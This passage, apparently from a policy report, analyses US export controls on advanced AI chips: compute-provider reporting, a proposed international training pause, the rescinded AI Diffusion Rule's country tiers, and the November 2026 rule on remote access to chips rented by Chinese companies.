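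Privacy concerns limit how much more information providers could collect. Customers put valuable code and data on rented machines, and some providers sell "confidential computing," in which the hardware encrypts a customer's work so that even the provider cannot read it. Egan and Heim say their scheme needs only high-level information such as chip-hours. That is true of the threshold, but their warning signs also include where IP addresses originate and large data flows to or from certain countries. A multinational company with staff in Shanghai might reasonably worry about such reports. Heim and colleagues note that some detailed technical records could also reveal something about the customer's data.

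A national rule also covers only some providers. The 2024 proposal applied to American cloud companies and required them to impose checks on their foreign resellers, but it explicitly excluded their foreign subsidiaries. It would not have covered Datasection in Japan or Aolani in Singapore. It was also limited to IaaS, so it probably would not have covered training on a managed platform, a gap that IAPS found in the Senate's Remote Access Security Act. If only American companies have to ask intrusive questions, some customers will go elsewhere. Egan and Heim therefore want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. If persuasion failed, the US government could threaten to withhold chips.

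Developers that own their data centers, such as Google and Meta, have no outside provider to check them and would have to report on themselves. Egan and Heim suggest including such companies but leave the details to later research. Even a separate provider may have an interest in the result of a check. Amazon and Google, for example, rent computing to Anthropic, have invested in it, and sell competing AI models.

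### Provider records in an international agreement

If governments agreed to limit the training of very large models, the same records could help them check compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global "Compute Pause Button," a set of controls that would stop training runs above an agreed size. Governments would set the limit, providers would check customers and refuse those without permission, and auditors would later examine the providers' computing logs. A worldwide registry of chips would help the auditors detect any machines a provider had left out of its logs. The researchers also want limits built into the chips so that the system would not depend entirely on honest records.

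They mention two kinds of limit, 10²⁵ operations for a single training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. At 16-bit precision, about 100,000 H100s reach the cluster limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be far below that limit but could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month at 40 percent utilization. Inspectors could check a cluster's size by counting chips, but to enforce the limit on a training run they would need trustworthy records of how long the chips worked together.

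Inspectors' main difficulty is trusting the cloud company's logs. A company that reports to its own government on a foreign customer has little reason to lie. Under an international pause, however, a state might want its own developers to keep training in secret, and could order the company to falsify its logs. Inspectors could compare the logs with electricity use, but a busy inference service also uses a great deal of power, so they would still have to tell training from inference while the operator tried to mislead them. Heim and colleagues expect this to become harder as customers gain stronger reasons to disguise their work, and a state would have stronger reasons than most customers.

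Confidential computing might eventually let hardware certify certain facts about a job, such as its size or which model was running, without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues think it needs more development before providers can offer it widely. States would also have to trust the chips that issued the certificates, and China might reasonably hesitate to rely on American chips.

A registry would have gaps from the start. The owners of chips smuggled into China, for example, would have little reason to declare them. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the political will for a pause does not yet exist and that some of their mechanisms are not ready. They argue that governments should start building the system now because preparing it could take longer than a crisis would allow. Critics can answer that governments may use detailed records of who is training what for industrial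 espionage or to protect favored companies. An agreement would therefore also need rules on who may read the logs and what they may do with them.

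## The AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide allocation of chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, is the United States' only attempt to decide, in a single scheme, how much advanced AI computing almost every country could have. The Biden administration released it on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the scheme never operated.

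BIS was concerned that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the existing controls. It also wanted to limit where anyone could build clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. The new rule therefore required a license for chips above the main performance threshold wherever they were going, but exempted most of the sales that BIS considered safe.

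### Three tiers of countries

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose them because their governments had measures to stop diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Buyers there could get unlimited chips after signing a one-time certificate about how they would use them. The buyers also had to be headquartered in the top tier, so the French subsidiary of a Polish company could not use this exemption.

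The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries. Companies based there still needed a license for any quantity, and BIS would normally refuse it.

All other countries, about 120 of them, were in the middle tier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Each of these countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027 combined. BIS would normally approve license applications until a country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them. The allocation did not depend on a country's size, so India and Iceland would have had the same amount. A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

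Small orders did not count toward a country's allocation. Any buyer outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to a whole corporate group, so a company could not multiply it by creating subsidiaries. But unrelated companies could each use it in full, so thirty of them could together have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than their country's three-year allocation.

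### Validated operators

A company that wanted more chips in a middle-tier country could apply to BIS for "validated end user" status, an advance approval to receive chips for its data centers. These chips did not count against the country's allocation either. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed the status.

Companies from the top tier could apply for universal status, a single approval to build data centers anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau. They could put no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power in countries outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with 3 million H100s, for example, could have placed 750,000 in the middle tier, including up to 210,000 in Malaysia.

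Companies from the middle tier could also apply for national status, but they needed a separate approval for each country. Their limit rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

To meet the security conditions, an operator had to comply with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for ordinary cloud services, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access, stop depending on Chinese AI chips and certain Chinese network equipment, and report twice a year where their chips were. National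 operators also had to list their customers and explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. One method BIS suggested was to measure how long signals take to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby.

### What a Malaysian company could have obtained

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur wanted to start an AI business in 2026. Before the rule, it could have bought any number of H100s without an American license. Under the rule, it would have had these options:

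| Route | Limit, in H100s | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without a license | 1,700 a year | Direct purchase and a certificate for the seller |
| Buy with a license | A share of Malaysia's 50,000 | Firm order; license normally valid for one year |
| Become a national validated operator | 270,000 by the end of 2026; 320,000 in 2027 | Security standards, regular reports, and an arrangement between the two governments |
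| Rent from a validated operator | None for the tenant | No training of the most advanced closed models |

A company building an application for Malaysian banks would probably have needed no more than 1,700 chips a year. A cloud company would have needed one of the other routes. Planning a business around a license was risky because competitors could use up the allocation first. Validated status removed that risk, but it required the company to build a much more secure data center and its government to reach an arrangement with the United States.

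Renting from an American company would often have been the easiest way to get large amounts of computing. Four American providers with 3 million H100s each could together have installed 840,000 in Malaysia, about 17 times the country's own allocation. So the rule allowed a lot of computing in the middle tier but favored American and allied owners. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as an advantage, because it would spread American technology while keeping frontier training at home.

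### Remote training and the control on weights

The rule tried to stop anyone based outside the top tier from using rented chips to train the most advanced models. Validated operators could not rent out computing for this purpose without BIS's permission, and buyers in the top tier had to promise in their certificates to follow a similar restriction. The limit applied equally to Malaysian, Indian and Chinese tenants. The rule did not ban Chinese companies from renting chips, and tenants could still run finished models and train smaller ones.

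BIS defined the models it was concerned about as closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule also required a license to send their weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would normally refuse it for recipients based outside the top tier. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, these would have been the first export controls on AI model weights.

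BIS controlled model weights because a buyer who had them could avoid the chip controls altogether. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but someone who steals the weights can copy them instantly and use them permanently. Direct access to the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. BIS did not control the weights of weaker models because they were already stored around the world. The rule still allowed people to use even the most advanced models over the internet.

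The control on weights also affected rentals inside the United States, which BIS's 2009 opinion had left outside export law. Because the weights were a controlled item, a foreign customer that trained a covered model in Virginia would have needed a license to export them. BIS told American cloud providers to ask such customers about their plans and warned that a provider could be aiding a violation if the customer exported the weights without a license. The control also applied to weights produced abroad on chips covered by US rules.

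The rule exempted published model weights. BIS decided that open-weight models did more good than harm for the time being, because small companies and independent researchers use them, and it knew of no such model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption also covered closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so the control would have narrowed as open models improved.

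These limits would probably not have covered much of the Chinese training described earlier. All six models in which DePue found traces of Blackwell chips are open-weight, and at least some were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The largest cluster he priced had about 4,300 Blackwell chips. In 90 days, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At 8-bit precision they would perform twice as many, still below the threshold.

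The limits on chip numbers would have mattered more for some of these leases. Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s for ByteDance in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, above the country's allocation of 790 million. Aolani could have installed them all only if Malaysia had negotiated a higher allocation or Aolani had become a validated operator. Indosat's 2,304 chips in Jakarta, which INF Tech rents, total about 83 million TPP. That is three times the annual amount allowed without a license but about a tenth of Indonesia's allocation, so BIS might well have approved the purchase. It could have attached conditions on who used the chips.

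Datasection's leases would have been a harder case, because Japan and Australia were in the top tier. The company could have bought its 15,000 B200s freely after promising not to rent them out for covered training. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in about three months. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that buyers could not rent out access "sufficient to train" a covered model, which might have prohibited Tencent's lease however Tencent used the chips. But the regulation prohibits access "for training" such models, so the lease would have been allowed if Tencent trained only smaller ones.

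### Objections to the rule

Many American allies were in the middle tier. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, which also excluded 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration later said that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status."

Supporters could reply that the caps were less strict than they looked, since small orders did not count toward them, governments could double their allocations, and validated operators could go far beyond them. That is a good answer to a Polish hospital or university that only needed computing, but it doesn't fully answer the Polish government. Poland would still have had to negotiate for what Germany got automatically, and Polish companies could own fewer chips than their German competitors.

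Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach," and a senior White House official replied that the United States had little time to protect its lead, according to Defense One (2025). The official said that American models were an estimated six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. MeriTalk reports that other industry executives expected the rule to hold back AI progress and innovation in the United States.

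Companies also had practical reasons to object. A seller would have had to check where each buyer's parent company was based, collect certificates, and find out how much the buyer had received from every other seller that year. The White House said that the exemption for small orders would speed up sales, and that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to qualify. The exemption would have sped up sales to countries whose buyers had previously needed licenses. But sales to Poland or Malaysia had not required a license, and under the exemption they would have required a certificate, with a copy for BIS. BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions, but this did not include the cost of securing data centers.

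The rule might also have helped Chinese chipmakers. A country that has used up its allocation of American chips has an obvious reason to consider Huawei's, and once its engineers have learned Huawei's software, it may not switch back. The Biden administration wanted the opposite, and TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* describes the rule as an attempt to protect America's market share against Chinese technology. The conditions for validated operators supported that aim by requiring companies to give up Chinese AI chips to get the largest allocations of American ones. A quick shift to Chinese suppliers seems unlikely because so few Huawei chips are available for export, but the risk would have grown as Chinese production increased. The rule never operated, so there is no evidence of how buyers would have responded.

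### The decision not to enforce it

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened companies and stifled American innovation. It promised a replacement but gave no date. The earlier chip controls stayed in force, as Kirkland & Ellis (2025) told clients.

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day. One warned companies about using Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, and another explained how to avoid selling to smugglers. The second recommended extra checks on data centers of 10 megawatts or more because they could provide a lot of computing for training Chinese models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. At two kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts would power about 5,000 Blackwell chips.

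The third document, the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with training models for Chinese customers. BIS said that access to advanced chips for AI training could help D:5 countries and Macau develop weapons of mass destruction or support their military intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, a company might therefore need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train models for customers headquartered in those places. An American who helped with such training might also need a license.

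The word "might" was important because a license was not always required. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the requirement applied when a company knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller that knew only that ByteDance would use its chips to train a commercial chatbot could reasonably conclude that it needed no license. The documents were not regulations, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that they raised expectations about what sellers should find out. A company that had read the guidance would find it harder to claim later that it had no reason for suspicion.

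### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but left it in the regulations, where it had rewritten some of the older controls. Because the rule required a license for the most powerful chips everywhere, it had removed them from the provision that applied the headquarters test outside the countries already subject to controls. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, someone reading the regulations could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia was free to buy H100s. This is probably the ambiguity that BIS resolved on May 31, 2026, when it confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring trace the confusion to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule.

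Chinese companies continued renting in the meantime, and many of the leases described earlier date from this period. National Law Review describes data centers multiplying in countries near China to meet the demand. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule explains at most part of this, since some of the leases began earlier and the rule would have allowed many of the smaller ones. But the rule would have capped the supply of chips to Malaysia and Indonesia and required regular reports from the largest operators there.

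BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that introduced its new control on remote access. The rescission removed the country allocations, the exemption for small orders, and the control on weights along with their category on the Commerce Control List. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts that BIS kept. One lets companies send advanced chips to most countries for manufacturing, development or storage without a license, so that the controls don't interrupt the supply chain.

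American export rules cover a foreign-made chip if its production depended on certain American technology. Before 2025, this applied only to chips going to particular groups of countries or to a company based in a D:5 country or Macau. The Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination, and BIS kept that extension. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so the extension gives BIS a legal basis for controlling them when they are shipped from there to a data center in Malaysia, even if they never pass through the United States.

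## The US remote access rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a US license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that they know rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. BIS introduced this requirement in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect before the agency collected comments. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could then amend the rule.

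The 132-page document also requires licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, tightens the rules for factories that make chips for other companies, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review describes the new controls as closing three ways Chinese companies could get computing power: renting it, diverting chips through third countries, and having foreign factories make chips they designed.

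BIS normally writes American export controls itself, but BIS (2026) announced this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. BIS gave no reason for this in the announcement. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The Commerce Department was under pressure, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help it answer its critics. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. That scandal concerns sales of Nvidia chips to China, whereas the rule's main provision covers the rental of chips that stay abroad.

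### When a shipment needs a license

The main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, covers advanced chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a license to export or reexport these items, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. For rented AI computing, these are mostly Chinese companies.

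The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. BIS decides on license applications case by case, and the usual exceptions do not apply. BIS can also notify a company that particular shipments need a license because they might end up in such a data center.

Read literally, the requirement depends on the data center's business as a whole, regardless of who will use the new chips. If a site in Japan already provided more than 12 million TPP to Tencent, a supplier would need a license to send the site more chips, even if those chips were for a Japanese bank.

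"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the export rules, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian company buys 2,000 B200s for local universities, and a ByteDance subsidiary later asks to rent 400 of them. Those 400 chips have an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million, so the Norwegian company would need a license to accept. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips don't move. According to WilmerHale, the rule applies to whoever has the hardware, including an operator that played no part in importing it. American cloud companies' foreign data centers are not exempt.

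Companies can't avoid the rule by building American chips into foreign products either. Under the usual "de minimis" provisions, a foreign product with a small share of American content can fall outside US export law. Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't rely on those provisions if they know someone will use the chips in a restricted way.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS did not convert the threshold into numbers of chips, but National Law Review did. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

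12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s before the requirement applies. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so its limit is 333 chips. That allows four racks of 72 B200s, but not five.

INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta has 32 such racks totaling 83 million TPP, about seven times the threshold. The other leases with known chip counts are also well above it. The table counts every chip as a B200.

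| Tenant and provider | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance from Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 | Over 72 million | Over 6 |
| INF Tech from Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent from Datasection, Japan and Australia | Up to 15,000 | Up to 540 million | Up to 45 |
| ByteDance from Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

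WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import more than twice as much without a license. Renting 757 H100s would cost about $10.6 million a year at $1.60 per chip-hour, the price implied by Tencent's canceled deal with Oracle. At 40 percent utilization, the chips would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for extra obligations. That much computing could be useful to a startup, but training a frontier model would take far more.

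TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a lease lasts. As the rule is worded, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, but one who leases 700 for three years does not. At 40 percent utilization, the longer lease would supply about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 400 times as many as the weekend rental. Chip counts are easier to check than operations, but they are a poor guide to how large a model a customer could train over a long lease.

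Lawyers also disagree about whose computing counts toward the total. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s at one site, each has about 1.6 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to each company separately, while WilmerHale describes it as applying to all restricted companies together. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese law firm, considers the question open. Adding all the customers together would make it harder to split a large lease among several companies, but one startup's lease could then put a data center over the limit because of computing rented by unrelated tenants.

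### Linked data centers

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites. BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The connection can be digital, so the sites could be in different cities.

According to AnJie Broad, two sites that belong to the same company count separately if they can't share work. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests that operators consider keeping the computing for restricted customers separate from the rest.

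A Chinese company could avoid the rule by splitting its rentals among unconnected providers. It could rent 700 H100s from each of five providers, for a total of 3,500, without any provider passing the threshold. This would work for inference but poorly for training one large model.

### Access through another company

The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company, so it can apply even when a different company rents the chips. Suppose a Singaporean software company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a client in Shanghai. Even if the software company has no Chinese owners, the computing is for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, where BIS explains the rule, as covering customers that train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them.

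The second part could be very broad. A developer clearly provides a model when it gives a Chinese company a copy of the weights, but it is less clear whether it does so when its model runs in a Japanese data center and answers questions from Alibaba's staff. If that counts, the rule could restrict the sale of AI services as well as the rental of chips, much as the House version of the Remote Access Security Act might. Someone would then have to work out how much of the data center's computing was "for" Alibaba, which is hard when thousands of customers share the same chips.

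The only notable exception is for "commercial recommender systems," which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. TikTok's video feed is an obvious candidate. The system must serve only this purpose, and the exporter must file a report with BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify, so ByteDance could not use the exception for a cluster that both selected videos and trained a chatbot, even at different times. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) adds that other license requirements may still apply to an exempt system.

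### What the seller has to ask

Export rules already expected sellers to look into their customers, and a seller of chips or servers now also has to look into its customers' customers. To show that it had no knowledge of a restricted use, the seller should obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers and be able to give that information to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

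If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

The new rule changes what happens when ownership is hard to trace. For example, the Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia did so through a local firm with an offshore holding company. A seller that knew about this tenant would now have to find out who was behind the holding company, and failing to do so would count against the seller. The rental could still go ahead if the seller received a false but convincing answer.

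The questions about control go further than the headquarters test in the license requirement. A Singaporean company with a Chinese controlling shareholder might have no parent company in China, for example if that shareholder is a person. Holland & Knight think the rule may be adopting a broader reading of "ultimate parent" that includes control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the license requirement itself covers companies under Chinese ownership or control. AnJie Broad keep closer to the headquarters test and say that having Chinese employees, a Chinese founder or Chinese minority shareholders does not by itself decide whether a company is covered. A careful seller will probably stop and ask BIS if a customer is under Chinese control.

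Even when sellers don't need a license, they must tell the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if it later uses the hardware to provide restricted access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says they must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on customer checks. An operator that has received this notice can hardly claim later that it didn't know about the rule.

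### Five more countries

BIS also requires companies to get a license to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. This separate requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips and has no 12 million TPP minimum. A Malaysian company that wants a single server of H100s for its own use therefore needs its supplier to have a license, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it 1,700 chips a year without one.

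BIS will decide case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. It may also add countries to the list.

The requirement does not apply when the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers that rely on this exemption must send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

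Under this provision, Microsoft could therefore receive chips for its own data center in Johor without a license, while a nearby Malaysian competitor would need one. Section 744.24 still applies, though. Oracle's supplier would need a license to provide more chips for a site in Malaysia where ByteDance rents more than 12 million TPP, even though Oracle is American.

Holland & Knight also lists a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved companies. Other law firms' summaries name only the five countries. The practical difference may be small, because Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that shipments to most of the Middle East already needed a license in 2025.

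BIS also threatened governments that let companies evade the rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists possible responses, including restrictions on imports from those countries, new license requirements, and lower status under US export rules. BIS could also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

The rule's restrictions on chip factories concern computing that Chinese companies might otherwise own. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips, and the rule gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show otherwise. If BIS has neither approved nor authorized a chip's designer, they now need a license to transfer such chips to any destination. Holland & Knight points out that this also affects Israeli companies, which can't qualify as authorized and so face immediate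 disruption if they lack BIS approval.

### The deadline for existing leases

Many foreign data centers were already renting chips to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Those providing "significant" computing before publication have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks it means more than 12 million TPP. Lin reports that BIS guidance from December 2026 gives the same deadline.

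AnJie Broad stresses that an operator must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it. A data center could lose the right to continue because BIS was slow. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect get a shorter grace period. According to Dechert, those aboard a carrier under an actual order on November 19 could still travel under the old rules if they arrived by December 21.

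It is unclear which law an operator would break by continuing after February 17 without a license, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify one. If the chips arrived legally in 2025 and the same Chinese tenant has used them ever since, nobody has exported anything new or changed the use. AnJie Broad warns that BIS might still call it an unauthorized change of use, which could lead to fines or a place on the Entity List.

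Under the rule, operators risk "future export restrictions," which may matter more than a fine. A growing cloud company needs new chips every year, and BIS can refuse licenses for them. The restrictions would matter much less to an operator that never plans to buy American chips again.

### BIS's authority over rented computing

Since 2009, BIS had told companies that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to claim authority over that service, including when a foreign company provides it. The firm adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS believed it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the act.

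BIS can answer that the rule still regulates chips. BIS has long made licenses depend on what the recipient will do with an item, and it is doing the same when it asks whether ByteDance will end up using a server. An agency's support for a bill also doesn't prove that it lacks the power already, because a clear statute would at least prevent lawsuits.

This answer supports some parts of the rule better than others. BIS has a strong case for requiring a license for a new shipment to Malaysia, since a shipment is an export whatever happens afterwards. Its case is reasonable when an operator starts serving a Chinese tenant, because export rules already define a transfer within a country to include a change of use. Its case is weakest when an existing lease continues unchanged, because BIS then seems to be requiring a license for the service alone.

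*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule considerably narrows the older advice but does not overturn it. For instance, a foreigner who uses ordinary software on an American server is still not receiving an export.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's work under it from most of the general law that companies use to sue federal agencies. A company challenging the rule in court would therefore probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, an argument that best fits the rule's application to existing leases.

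### The claim that some leases were already illegal

BIS also says some of these arrangements have needed a license since 2023, based on the words "for an entity" in the headquarters test introduced that year. In the 2026 preamble, which Holland & Knight quote, BIS says the test always covered chips that a restricted company receives, chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, and chips in a data center where a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

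This older control has no 12 million TPP threshold, so it could apply to a very small data center with one Chinese tenant. INF Tech's lease, reportedly lined up before Indosat bought the chips, is an obvious candidate. Whether INF Tech used more than half of the computing depends partly on whether one counts only its cluster or everything in the building. Nscale got 73 percent of its 2025 revenue from a ByteDance subsidiary, but the test concerns computing at a data center, so company-wide revenue can't show whether the control applies. Nvidia has instructed its cloud customers to sell at least 51 percent of their capacity to non-Chinese companies, which would keep them below the test's threshold.

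Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable," and BIS's own record gives companies plenty to contest them with:

- In October 2023, in the same document as the headquarters test, BIS wrote that it was still evaluating what to do about rented computing.
- In May 2025, according to Mondaq, BIS's guidance treated training for Chinese companies in rented data centers as a red flag. If a data center used mainly by a Chinese company already needed a license for its chips, it is odd that BIS did not mention this.
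- In its 2026 guidance on the headquarters test, BIS said that bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

BIS's best reply is that "for" is a broad word. If a Malaysian company buys 1,000 chips only because ByteDance has agreed to rent all of them, it is natural to say that it bought them for ByteDance. This argument is more persuasive than the 50 percent test, which National Law Review presents as BIS's interpretation of the older control. The 2023 rule did not expressly apply to rented computing, so a company with a Chinese tenant using 55 percent of its machines could hardly have guessed that it was breaking the rule.

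American courts are generally reluctant to let an agency punish a company under an interpretation that the company had no fair way of anticipating. Even so, the advice to self-report puts companies in a difficult position. Reporting an old lease gives BIS evidence of a violation that a court might not recognize, but staying silent risks a harsher penalty if BIS is right.

### Data centers inside the United States

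The rule does not appear to cover chips in American data centers. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and that a chip installed in Virginia has not left the United States. The instructions on customer checks refer to a "foreign data center," and the preamble refers to data centers outside the United States.

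As a result, a supplier needs a license to send chips to a Norwegian data center that will rent 758 H100s to ByteDance, but an American cloud company could rent ByteDance 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a license. Older restrictions on helping foreign weapons programs still apply to such rentals, but the rule adds no new ones if the chips are used for an ordinary commercial model.

BIS even removed one restriction that would have affected such rentals when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. BIS's legal theory depends on hardware being moved abroad or its use there being changed. Extending the rule to domestic data centers would therefore probably require either a new control on what leaves the country, such as model weights, or a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

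## What the November 2026 rule changes for China, host countries and providers

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, so the effects reported in the rule's first few weeks came mostly from companies acting before they had to. Claims about larger effects, such as how many months the rule will delay Chinese developers, are still forecasts.

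### The first weeks

Suppliers and lenders reacted fastest. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Bankers began reassessing loans for chips that Aolani planned to rent to ByteDance. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), a Kuala Lumpur banker says his institution has put new deals on hold and that the industry may need three to six months to get clarity. The same article cites two postponed fundraisings as signs of caution: DayOne's share listing and a $1.5 billion property trust planned by AirTrunk, another operator in Malaysia.

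Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, The Information reported in the week the rule came out. At Datasection's price, $150 million would rent about 1,850 B200s for three years, more than five times what the rule allows without a license. Moonshot has since stepped up its search for computing in Europe, where the same limit applies. Other Chinese companies are exploring American and European data centers through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Industry insiders told the newspaper that such arrangements are risky and that clusters large enough for training will be hard to find.

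The reported delays to Chinese models are weaker evidence. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its flagship model with about 3 trillion weights. But the rule was only days old by then, and one of The Business Times' unnamed sources partly blames American companies' defenses against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The same source thinks the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

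Moonshot's next major model, K4, could also be delayed if the company loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally arrive around January 2027. A person familiar with the company says the interval could stretch to a year or more without that computing, with K4 coming out around the middle of 2027.

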